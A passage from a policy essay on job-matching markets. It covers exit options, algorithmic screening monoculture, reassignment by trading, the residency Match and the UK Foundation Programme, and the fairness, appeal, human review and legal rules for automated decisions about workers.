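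Staff of the House Judiciary Committee report that 35 percent of internal medicine programme directors opposed the change. Within two years the Match grew by more than 2,800 positions, or nearly 11 percent, though some of these may have been newly created.

There is a good argument for the policy. In gastroenterology, a working clearinghouse collapsed within a few years because hospitals withdrew their posts and hired early. If the most attractive residency programmes could hold back a few places, they could again press students for early answers.

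However, being able to stay out also gives people influence over the system. The organisers of the first Match planned to use an algorithm that penalised students for putting an ambitious choice first. In 1951 the students voted as a group not to use it, and the organisers adopted the students' version. Hospitals then had 10,400 places for 6,000 graduates, so they could not easily ignore a boycott. Applicants now outnumber places, and a student who stays out has almost no other way to become a practising doctor.

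Students at American medical schools can withdraw from the Match before the ranking deadline, but the NRMP agreement then bars them from accepting a post outside it until the second round is over. A clearinghouse could give applicants somewhat more freedom by letting programmes hire a few people directly, provided those people could still give up the job and enter the match. Programmes could then do little to trap people with early offers, which was also the case when gastroenterology brought back its clearinghouse.

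### Gig workers can lose exits without a ban

Uber drivers seem freer to leave than participants in any clearinghouse, because they can log off whenever they like, but Uber has limited their freedom to refuse individual trips. The UK Supreme Court examined its practices in *Uber v Aslam* (2021), a case about whether drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage. Uber repeatedly warned drivers who declined or cancelled too many trips, and if they did not improve, the app logged them off for ten minutes. Drivers whose average rating stayed too low could lose their accounts.

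Ten minutes is a small penalty, but a driver who doesn't know how further refusals will be penalized may accept trips she would rather decline. Deactivation is far more serious, especially for someone who has bought or leased a car for the work. A platform that wants drivers to be able to use their right to decline should publish how refusals affect later offers. A regulator could check this by comparing the offers made to drivers who have just declined several trips with those made to drivers in the same area who haven't.

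Changing platforms can also mean losing a reputation, since a driver with 3,000 good reviews starts with none at a rival. The court noted that Uber restricted contact between drivers and passengers so that they could not form a relationship beyond the single ride. Reputation has become more valuable on some sites since AI made good cover letters easy to write, so workers there now lose more by leaving, which makes it easier for a platform to cut their pay.

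The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives platform workers a right to take data about their work with them, including ratings and reviews. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The right will do little for workers if a rival platform can't verify the data or ignores it. A rating of 4.7 out of 5 may also be excellent on one platform and close to the threshold for dismissal on another, so a useful record would show how the worker compared with others doing the same work, as well as the raw score.

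### When many employers use the same model

An office worker rejected by one employer can normally apply to the next. That option helps less if both employers use the same software to screen applicants.

Suppose a screening model wrongly rejects 20 percent of capable applicants, and each of them applies to five employers. If the employers use separate models that make independent mistakes, all five will reject about one in 3,000 capable applicants (0.2⁵). If they share one model that gives each applicant the same score every time, all five will reject one in five. The employers may not notice these mistakes, because they can still fill their posts.

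Economists and computer scientists call this *algorithmic monoculture*. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024) model a market where many applicants and employers compete. In their model, employers who share an algorithm generally hire less suitable people than employers who judge applicants separately, as long as extreme errors are rare. One reason is that when one employer misjudges a good applicant, the next does not make a fresh assessment.

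But when employers share a screening model, more of the people who get jobs get their first choice, because an applicant who impresses one employer impresses them all and can pick a favourite. A shared model is also fairer to people who send few applications, which matters now that AI agents can apply for hundreds of jobs. Suppose an unsuitable applicant has a 5 percent chance of getting past any one screen. With independent screens, 100 applications give a 99 percent chance of passing at least one. With a shared model, the chance stays at 5 percent however many applications they send.

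Employers that buy from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes, so applicants may not get truly separate chances. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The researchers also tested models on screening CVs and found effects on hiring like those the theory predicts, but they did not follow real applicants from one employer to another.

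The best-known legal case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software to thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used the software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

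In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of those employers. In May 2025 she provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action. People aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's system since September 2020 could ask to join. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. The 2025 ruling allowed other applicants to be told about the case but did not decide whether the software discriminates.

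A hundred rejections don't prove that employers were all using the same score for Mobley, because they could have reached the same view separately. To find out, an investigator would need his score at each employer and the settings each employer chose. Applicants rarely see this information. A vendor could help by not reusing one employer's score for another, and by telling applicants when several rejections rested on the same fact, since that fact might be wrong.

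### When benefit rules turn advice into an order

An unemployed person can't always ignore a public employment service's job recommendations, even if the service describes its software as a recommender. In Germany, someone on unemployment insurance can lose several weeks' benefit if the employment agency proposes a suitable job and they turn it down without a good reason. If officials pass on the software's suggestions as formal proposals, the software is in effect assigning work to anyone who can't live without the benefit.

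Making unemployed people apply for jobs or lose money also damages the data. The records don't distinguish people who apply to avoid losing money from people who want the job. A model trained on those applications will predict that unemployed people want whatever jobs it sends them, and will keep sending them similar ones.

The service should therefore separate suggestions from proposals that carry a penalty for refusal, and a caseworker who has spoken to the person should approve each of those proposals. It can test whether people feel free to ignore suggestions by telling a randomly chosen group, in plain words, that nothing will happen if they ignore them. If applications in that group drop sharply, many of its earlier applications were probably not voluntary.

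### Swapping after the match

A good assignment can become a bad one when people move, have children or discover that they dislike the work. Norway's general practitioner (GP) system provides unusually detailed evidence, although it matches patients to doctors rather than workers to jobs.

Everyone in the Norwegian health insurance scheme has a named GP, and each GP has a maximum number of patients. Since 2016, patients have been able to join the waiting list for one other GP while keeping their current one, but they can move only when a place becomes vacant. Huitfeldt, Marone and Waldinger (2025), in *Designing Dynamic Reassignment Mechanisms*, found that some patients were waiting for each other's doctors and had no way to trade.

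The same could happen with jobs. Ana works at X and wants to move to Y, Boris works at Y and wants Z, and Chen works at Z and wants X. If each has to wait for a vacancy, all three stay where they are. Top trading cycles, the rule that would let Boris and Chen exchange jobs in the earlier example, finds such loops and moves everyone in them at once.

When the researchers applied the rule to the waiting lists of December 2019, 15 percent of the patients could have switched immediately. Applying it every month since 2016 would have made the lists 23 percent shorter, if patients had asked for the same doctors. Moving house was a particularly strong predictor of wanting to switch, so the original choice was probably not a bad one for many of these patients.

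The researchers then simulated how patients would respond to the new rule. The average gain was equivalent to cutting travel time to the doctor by 0.7 minutes for every patient in the country. The average is small because it includes everyone, and most people are not trying to switch at any given time. Raising every GP's limit by about 2.5 percent would have produced the same benefit.

Patients of unpopular doctors were worse off, however. Nobody was waiting for their places, so they had nothing to trade, and they waited longer because others could swap ahead of them. Huitfeldt and colleagues therefore tried giving these patients priority for vacancies. This kept 56 percent of the gain and left them as well off as before. Deferred acceptance, which respected everyone's place in the queue, produced almost no gain.

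A doctor in an unpopular village post is in much the same position as these patients. If a health service let its staff swap posts, doctors in pleasant cities could trade with each other while she remained in the village. Priority for city vacancies after two years would give her a way to leave, and might make more doctors willing to go to the village.

Jobs are harder to swap than GPs because employers care whom they get. Swapping is most feasible within one large employer, such as a health service or an army, where each manager could reject a newcomer who lacked the necessary skills. People who expect to swap may also rank popular jobs highly just to have something to trade, as the Amsterdam court feared would happen with school places. Holding the first swaps a year after the match would discourage this, since anyone who tried it would have to do the job for a year.

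### Designing exits and testing them

A binding period should last no longer than the employer needs to recover what it spent on the worker. If moving and training someone costs $6,000, and the worker then brings in $1,500 a month more than their pay, four months is enough. The employer can check the length by plotting resignations by month. A large jump just after the period ends suggests that people had wanted to leave earlier but were bound to stay.

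A penalty for leaving early is easier to justify if it has a cap, such as two months' pay, and shrinks the longer the worker stays. Workers also need to know the amount before they commit. The operator can check this by asking a sample of them, before the ranking deadline, what they would owe if they left in the third month. If most can't say, workers don't know the penalty in advance, even if the contract states it.

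Letting people refuse their first assignment without penalty would help those who get one they could not have foreseen. But everyone with a mediocre post might refuse it in the hope of something better, leaving employers waiting. The second offer should therefore come from the posts still vacant after everyone else has had a turn. If people who refuse a post regularly get one they ranked higher, the rule is rewarding refusal and needs to change.

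For reassignment, the Norwegian researchers' measure, the share of people on the waiting list who could swap immediately, works well. An operator can calculate it every month without moving anybody, and start organising swaps when the share is large enough to justify the effort.

Portable records need more care, because a record that follows a worker everywhere can become a blacklist. The worker should decide when to share it, and old complaints should expire after a fixed time. The most direct way to test whether portable records help is to measure how many weeks experienced workers take to regain their previous earnings after changing platforms. If those who bring their records recover no faster than those who don't, the new platform isn't making much use of them.

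Finally, people who fail in the main route into an occupation need another one. Three years after rejecting applicants, an operator can count how many of them work in the occupation. Where one screening model serves most of the employers in a town, interviewing a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants would reveal the model's mistakes and give some of those applicants a way into jobs they could not otherwise reach.

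## Earning acceptance through explanation, appeal and representation

When too many people want the same jobs, some will get a post they did not want, whatever the rule. Whether they accept it depends partly on how bad the post is, but also on whether they think the procedure was fair and whether people like them had a say in the rules.

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested how having a say affects people's sense of fairness. They gave students a task and set each of them a target. Some students could comment before the target was fixed, some only afterwards, once it could no longer change, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards still thought it fairer than those who could not comment did.

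An operator could exploit this by inviting complaints and ignoring them. A procedure therefore shouldn't be judged only by how people feel about it, and the operator should also publish how often objections change decisions.

### Why many Russians remember placement fondly

Soviet graduates usually faced the placement commission in person, so they could explain their circumstances, but they had little power to appeal. In Centropa's *Rita Vilkobrisskaya Biography*, a woman who graduated in 1955 recalls that the commission offered her placements in distant northern towns such as Yakutsk, although she had had tuberculosis. She telephoned her mother, who came to the institute and arranged for her to look for work herself.

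Employers then turned her down when they saw that her passport listed her nationality as Jewish. A lecturer's acquaintance eventually got her an assignment to a printing house. Her mother's intervention had kept her from being sent north, but it also took away the guaranteed job that would have protected her from discrimination by employers.

In *Nostalgia, Self-Determination, and Freedom of Choice*, Petrova and Sitnikova (2025) asked 90 working residents of Nizhny Novgorod what they thought of Soviet placement. The interviews took place between November 2023 and January 2024 and lasted about an hour and a half. The researchers coded each person's attitude as 1 (negative), 2 (neutral) or 3 (positive).

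| Age | People interviewed | Had been placed themselves | Average attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–60 | 20 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 36–50 | 25 | 2 | 2.45 |
| 22–35 | 45 | 0 | 1.95 |

The oldest group associated placement with a secure job, housing and pay, and usually named only one drawback, having to leave home. Some also felt they had owed the state for their education. The middle group sounded even more nostalgic. Most had looked for their first jobs during the economic collapse of the 1990s and had never had to go where a commission sent them. Young people cared most about freedom of choice, and liked the idea of bringing placement back even less than they liked the old system (1.86).

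Only 14 of the 90 had experienced placement, and they were recalling events from more than 30 years earlier. The sample also leaves out anyone the state sent away from Nizhny Novgorod who never returned. It is therefore weak evidence that graduates accepted their assignments at the time, but it does suggest that people value the guarantee of a job much more than the compulsion that came with it. A government could offer the guarantee alone by promising every graduate at least one suitable job and letting them refuse it.

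### How students' distrust changed the Match

By the mid-1990s many American medical students suspected that the Match favoured hospitals. The algorithm's rules did favour hospitals, because it worked much like deferred acceptance with hospitals proposing. In 1995 the American Medical Student Association and the consumer group Public Citizen attacked it publicly, and the NRMP's board asked Alvin Roth to design a replacement.

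Tests on earlier years' lists showed that letting applicants propose would change the result for only about one applicant in a thousand. The NRMP replaced its old algorithm with the applicant-proposing version anyway, starting with the 1998 match.

The change got hardly anyone a better post, but students no longer had to wonder why the rule favoured the other side. The NRMP could also give them a much better reason to rank programmes honestly. Nearly all the students in Rees-Jones and Skowronek's study two decades later trusted the NRMP to run the algorithm honestly. Nobody seems to have asked students about this before the change, so we can't tell how much of this trust it created. The fairer algorithm didn't settle other complaints either, and residents sued over their pay only four years after the NRMP introduced it.

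### The collapse of Britain's online system in 2007

Early in 2007 the British government moved applications for specialist medical training to a single website, the Medical Training Application Service (MTAS). Doctors could apply for up to four combinations of specialty and region, and a computer was meant to match them to posts after interviews. The application form gave a lot of weight to short written answers and little to a doctor's CV. More than 30,000 doctors applied for considerably fewer posts, and many with strong records got no interviews.

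In March thousands of junior doctors marched through London. A review panel then promised every eligible applicant in England an interview for their first choice, which changed the rules halfway through the process. In April journalists found that outsiders could read applicants' personal details on the site. The health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, abandoned the computer matching in May.

RemedyUK, a campaign group of junior doctors, asked the High Court to overturn the process. It lost, although the judge said many doctors had a justifiable sense of grievance. By then, a ruling for the group would have disrupted the jobs of thousands of other doctors.

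MTAS shows how quickly people can reject a system when they can't see why it turned them down. The shortage of posts would have disappointed many doctors anyway, but the form made their rejections look arbitrary, and the security failures made the organisers look incompetent. A trial in one specialty would have revealed most of these problems while hospitals could still use the old method. An AI matching system needs a similar trial, with a fallback that staff have practised.

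### Britain's change from scores to random ranks

New British doctors spend two years in the Foundation Programme, which assigns them first to a region, called a foundation school, and then to particular jobs. Until the 2024 intake, applicants with higher scores had priority. Half the score came from their record at medical school and half from a situational judgement test, in which they judged how a doctor should respond to problems at work. A computer now gives each applicant a random rank instead.

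The UK Foundation Programme Office (UKFPO), which runs the process, listed complaints that the old system was unfair, stressful and inconsistent between medical schools. Some groups of applicants also did worse on the test. In *Time for preference-informed foundation programme allocation?* (2023), Fung, Sam and colleagues argued that neither part of the score was fit for purpose and that ranking students made them compete when they should be learning to work in teams.

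Before making the change, the organisers held a public consultation. The doctors' magazine Pulse reported more than 14,500 responses, 66 percent of them in favour of random ranks. The British Medical Association (BMA), the Medical Schools Council and all four UK governments supported the change.

The first results still caused an outcry. The UKFPO's modelling had predicted that 79.5 percent of applicants would get their first choice of school, compared with 73.9 percent under the old system. One in four did not get it, according to the Doctors' Association UK's *Frustration as 25% of medical students not allocated first choice foundation school*. One likely reason is that applicants changed how they ranked the schools. Students with low scores used to have little chance of getting a popular region, but a random rank gave everyone the same chance. The UKFPO had said before the change that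 applicants might behave differently.

The Doctor, the BMA's magazine, describes a student who cried for three hours after learning where she had to go. *UK foundation programme recruitment needs urgent change* (Manton-Roseblade and Williams, 2025) describes another student, who learned from a short automated email that he had got his eighteenth and last choice. In *New allocation system for foundation training leaves doctors demoralised*, even a critic who felt that managers cared little about doctors accepted that the old scores were flawed.

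The change had strong support in the consultation, yet it made people very angry. Respondents did not yet know their own ranks, and many would never go through the new process themselves. Final-year students had also spent years earning marks that no longer counted. A better measure of acceptance would be to ask the same applicants about the rule before and after the draw, and look separately at those who drew badly.

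UKFPO's *Allocation to a Foundation School* explains that the rule aims to give as many applicants as possible their first choice. The computer goes down the ranked list of applicants once, giving each their first choice if it has a place left and otherwise skipping them. It then returns to the people it skipped and gives each their highest remaining choice. Someone who misses a popular first choice may therefore lose their second to applicants with worse ranks, as under immediate acceptance. Serial dictatorship in the same random order would avoid this problem, although fewer people might get their listed first choice.

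Applicants couldn't easily check the result either. They learned their schools on 7 March 2024, but UKFPO told them in *UKFP 2024 Allocation Key Points* (2024) they would not see their ranks until the job matching finished in July. Organisers could make such a draw easy to verify by announcing in advance that a public number, such as a national lottery result, will determine the order, and then telling everyone their rank at once.

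BMA's *Foundation Programme Allocation Review* (2023) supported random ranks but asked for the order to be reversed at the second stage, so that someone who drew a poor rank for a region would choose early among its jobs. BMA's *UK Foundation Programme recruitment* later called for applicants to be able to swap posts and for the UKFPO to involve them when it models changes. Reversing the order and allowing swaps would both help people who drew badly without going back to scores.

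A shortage of confirmed posts made matters worse. The BMA's *Nearly 700 final year medical students given “placeholder” spot* describes students who received a placeholder instead of a confirmed post. In October 2025, DAUK's *Proposals for reform of the UK Foundation Programme* still criticised poor communication and late allocations. No ranking method could have solved these problems.

The BMA had also asked for graduates of British medical schools to get priority over people who trained elsewhere (BMA, *UKFP Student Campaign Map*, 2024). The government introduced a bill to do this in January 2026 (Department of Health and Social Care, *Impact statement*, 2026). The law took effect in March, and the number of applicants per training place has since halved, according to Redacción Médica's *El blindaje del Gobierno británico a sus propios médicos desploma la competencia* (2026).

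British students at foreign medical schools lost priority under the new law. Times Higher Education's *British medical students abroad launch legal case over NHS places* (2026) reports that their lawyers claim that it breaches human rights. Whether or not they win, the case shows a limit of representation, since an association can get its members higher priority at the expense of people who have no vote in it.

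The UKFPO is keeping the same random method for 2027 entry. It also plans a review, for which the BMA has been collecting students' opinions through its *Foundation programme allocation system survey*.

### What happens when applicants know that AI is involved

Telling people that AI chose a job for them can discourage them from applying. In a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* found that participation was about a quarter lower when the message disclosed AI matching than when it credited a person or gave no source.

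*Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching* (Bana and Boudreau, 2023) reports an earlier version of the study, with 4,534 students at an American university. The students received emails about short paid projects. Employers had chosen keywords, and software had searched for them in students' LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could truthfully credit either the employer or an algorithm with the match. They also varied the hourly pay mentioned in the email. Disclosing the algorithm lowered the share of students who clicked on the job by 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 8.2 percent. Crediting the employer made almost no difference.

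There are at least two possible explanations. Some people may dislike algorithms, while others may expect more competition because software can invite thousands of candidates as easily as ten. The later version of the study emphasises people's expectations about competition, how well the AI would match them and what information it would use.

In the 2023 version, students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) accounted for most of the drop in clicks. In the later version, the link between expectations and participation was strongest among STEM students. These findings are compatible, because non-STEM students could react more strongly while STEM students' reactions depended more on their expectations. But they make it hard to attribute the whole effect to a single cause. The 2023 version measured clicks on short projects, so the effect on applications for permanent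 jobs could be smaller or larger.

If fear of competition is an important cause, a platform could address it by telling people how many others got the same recommendation. It could test whether this works by giving the number to a random half of recipients. Not disclosing the AI might get more clicks in the short run, but people who found out later would have good reason to distrust the platform.

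In Jabarian and Henkel's trial of AI interviews, 78 percent of the applicants who could choose between an AI and a human interviewer picked the AI. A person still made the hiring decision, which may have made the AI easier to accept. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* adds that offering this choice can affect who gets hired, so an employer that offers it should check whether some groups choose the AI more often than others.

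### Do explanations and human review make decisions seem fairer?

How fair people think an algorithm is can depend on what it decides. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked people to judge imaginary management decisions. They thought an algorithm was about as fair as a person at assigning tasks and making schedules, but less fair at hiring people and judging their work. Matching someone to a career involves both kinds of decision, so whether people accept it may depend on whether they think the software is assigning work or judging them.

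Explanations help less than one might expect. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Reuben Binns and colleagues compared four styles of explanation, including a list of the facts that influenced the decision and a comparison with a similar case. The style affected how just a decision seemed mainly when people could compare several styles, but an applicant normally sees only one.

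In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Lee and other colleagues had groups of people divide goods using an algorithm. Explaining the algorithm's standard of fairness did not by itself make the result seem fairer. Showing how it had reached the result sometimes made the result seem less fair, because people could see who had got more. But the result consistently seemed fairer when the group could adjust it.

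An explanation can lower trust by revealing that a decision was poor, and people are then right to object. Operators should therefore judge explanations by whether people can use them to find mistakes. They could test this by giving participants some decisions that contain a wrong fact and counting how many participants spot it.

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and colleagues asked people how they would want an algorithm's decision about them to be reviewed. People preferred a human reviewer, a quick answer and a chance to take part, and they thought human review with a chance to take part was the fairest. As in the other studies of explanations, the participants' jobs were not at stake, so the results are better evidence of what people expect from a review than of how they would react if the review went against them.

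### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824.99 million under this law, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently closed accounts whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The regulator's deputy chair said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

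The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through apps. Platforms must tell them how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and only a person may suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for a review of important decisions, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or substantially changing them. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to help the representatives.

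The right to consultation covers only people with an employment relationship. The directive presumes that this relationship exists if the platform controls a person's work, unless the company proves otherwise.

Only four EU countries put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The four are Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* ("Only four countries met the deadline to protect food couriers, taxi drivers and parcel carriers") (Haász, 2026).

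Germany had not published a draft, although the Bundesrat, its upper house, had urged the government to present one. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) discusses the request. Until Germany acts, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform but can still rely on the GDPR.

Under the EU's AI Act, software that filters job applicants, evaluates workers or assigns tasks based on workers' behaviour is high-risk. Employers that use it must have competent people oversee it and must tell workers and their representatives before introducing it. These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

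American rules vary by state and mostly require notice. Illinois requires employers to tell applicants if AI will analyse their video interviews and, since January 2026, to give notice when they use AI in other employment decisions. California's discrimination rules explicitly cover automated hiring tools. From January 2027, its privacy rules will require many businesses to give notice before using software to replace human judgement in decisions about work. Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed, entitled rejected applicants to the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct their data and an appeal, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect.

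New York City requires yearly bias audits of some hiring software, and employers must publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. But without a report, applicants can't tell whether the employer uses such software.

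### When human review is only a formality

A company can satisfy a rule on human review by having someone click "approve". In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic when Uber closed some drivers' accounts. Reviewers can also defer to software without being told to, as Swiss officials seem to have done with nearly all of GeoMatch's recommendations.

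California's privacy rules usefully define real human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A Dutch official who can't see why GeoMatch suggested a region would struggle to meet the first two conditions.

Reviewers also need time. Someone who reviews 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read a driver's account of a disputed trip. Reviewers should hear from the worker before deciding, and their managers shouldn't penalise them for overruling the software.

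If reviewers overturn few decisions, the software may be good or the reviewers may not be checking. An operator can find out which by secretly adding test cases with an obvious mistake, such as another driver's complaint in the file. If reviewers overturn 4 percent of ordinary decisions and 5 percent of the faulty ones, they probably aren't reading the files.

Speed matters too, since a driver may lose weeks of income before winning an appeal. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey may have attracted people with grievances, but even a much lower error rate would justify letting most workers keep working until someone has reviewed the case. Where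 a passenger's safety is at risk, the platform could suspend the driver at once and repay lost earnings if the accusation proves false.

### What each form of voice can change

Workers can object to a single fact, a decision or the rule itself, and each needs a different kind of voice.

| Form of voice | What it can change | What it usually leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting one's data | A decision that used a wrong fact | How much that fact counts |
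| Appeal to an independent body | An individual decision | A harsh rule that the operator applied correctly |
| Works council or union | How an employer monitors, scores and assigns its workers | Rules for people it has not hired |
| Seats on the governing body | The system's aims and rules | Anything the majority wants to keep |

Correcting data is the easiest kind of appeal. If software has recorded a nurse's three years in intensive care as three months, she can fix the mistake without arguing about how the model works. The operator then has to run the match again for her, or the correction will come too late to help. But if the model ranks her low because she took two years off to look after a child, her data are accurate and she needs another way to object.

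An appeal can deal with circumstances that the rule doesn't account for, such as a parent's illness after the ranking deadline. The person who hears it shouldn't work for the department that made the decision. Applicants in the residency match have no such person to turn to if the NRMP refuses them a waiver. Publishing anonymous summaries of past appeals would help people judge whether they have a case, and would show whether people in similar circumstances get similar answers.

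An individual worker cannot detect some problems alone. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling in Bologna that Deliveroo's system unlawfully gave riders less access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A rider could see that good shifts had become scarce, but finding out why required comparing many riders or knowing the rule. Unions and works councils are better placed to get that information and bargain over it.

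German works councils, which employees elect, have particularly strong powers. An employer generally needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if they can't agree. The council can also call in an expert on AI at the employer's expense. Self-employed gig workers and job applicants have no such council, and applicants' interests may conflict with those of existing staff. For example, a council might reasonably favour a rule that gives internal candidates the best vacancies.

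Unions can negotiate similar rights where the law doesn't provide them. In Spain, Just Eat's 2021 agreement with two large unions gave workers' representatives information about the company's algorithm and set up a joint committee to discuss it. Residents' unions could bargain over how a hospital's software assigns shifts, but they would need to act together to influence a national match.

Seats on the governing body let workers influence rules before they take effect. The students and residents on the NRMP's board can see proposals early and raise objections, but the other members can outvote them. A governing body could give workers more power without full control by requiring a majority of its worker members to approve any longer binding period or heavier penalty.

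People who are active in professional associations may have done well in the match, so a clearinghouse could reserve one board seat for someone who went unmatched and another for someone who got a post near the bottom of their list. Applicants from abroad also need a representative, since national associations may campaign against their interests. The board could publish each change its worker members proposed, how it voted and why, so that applicants could see whether those members had any influence.
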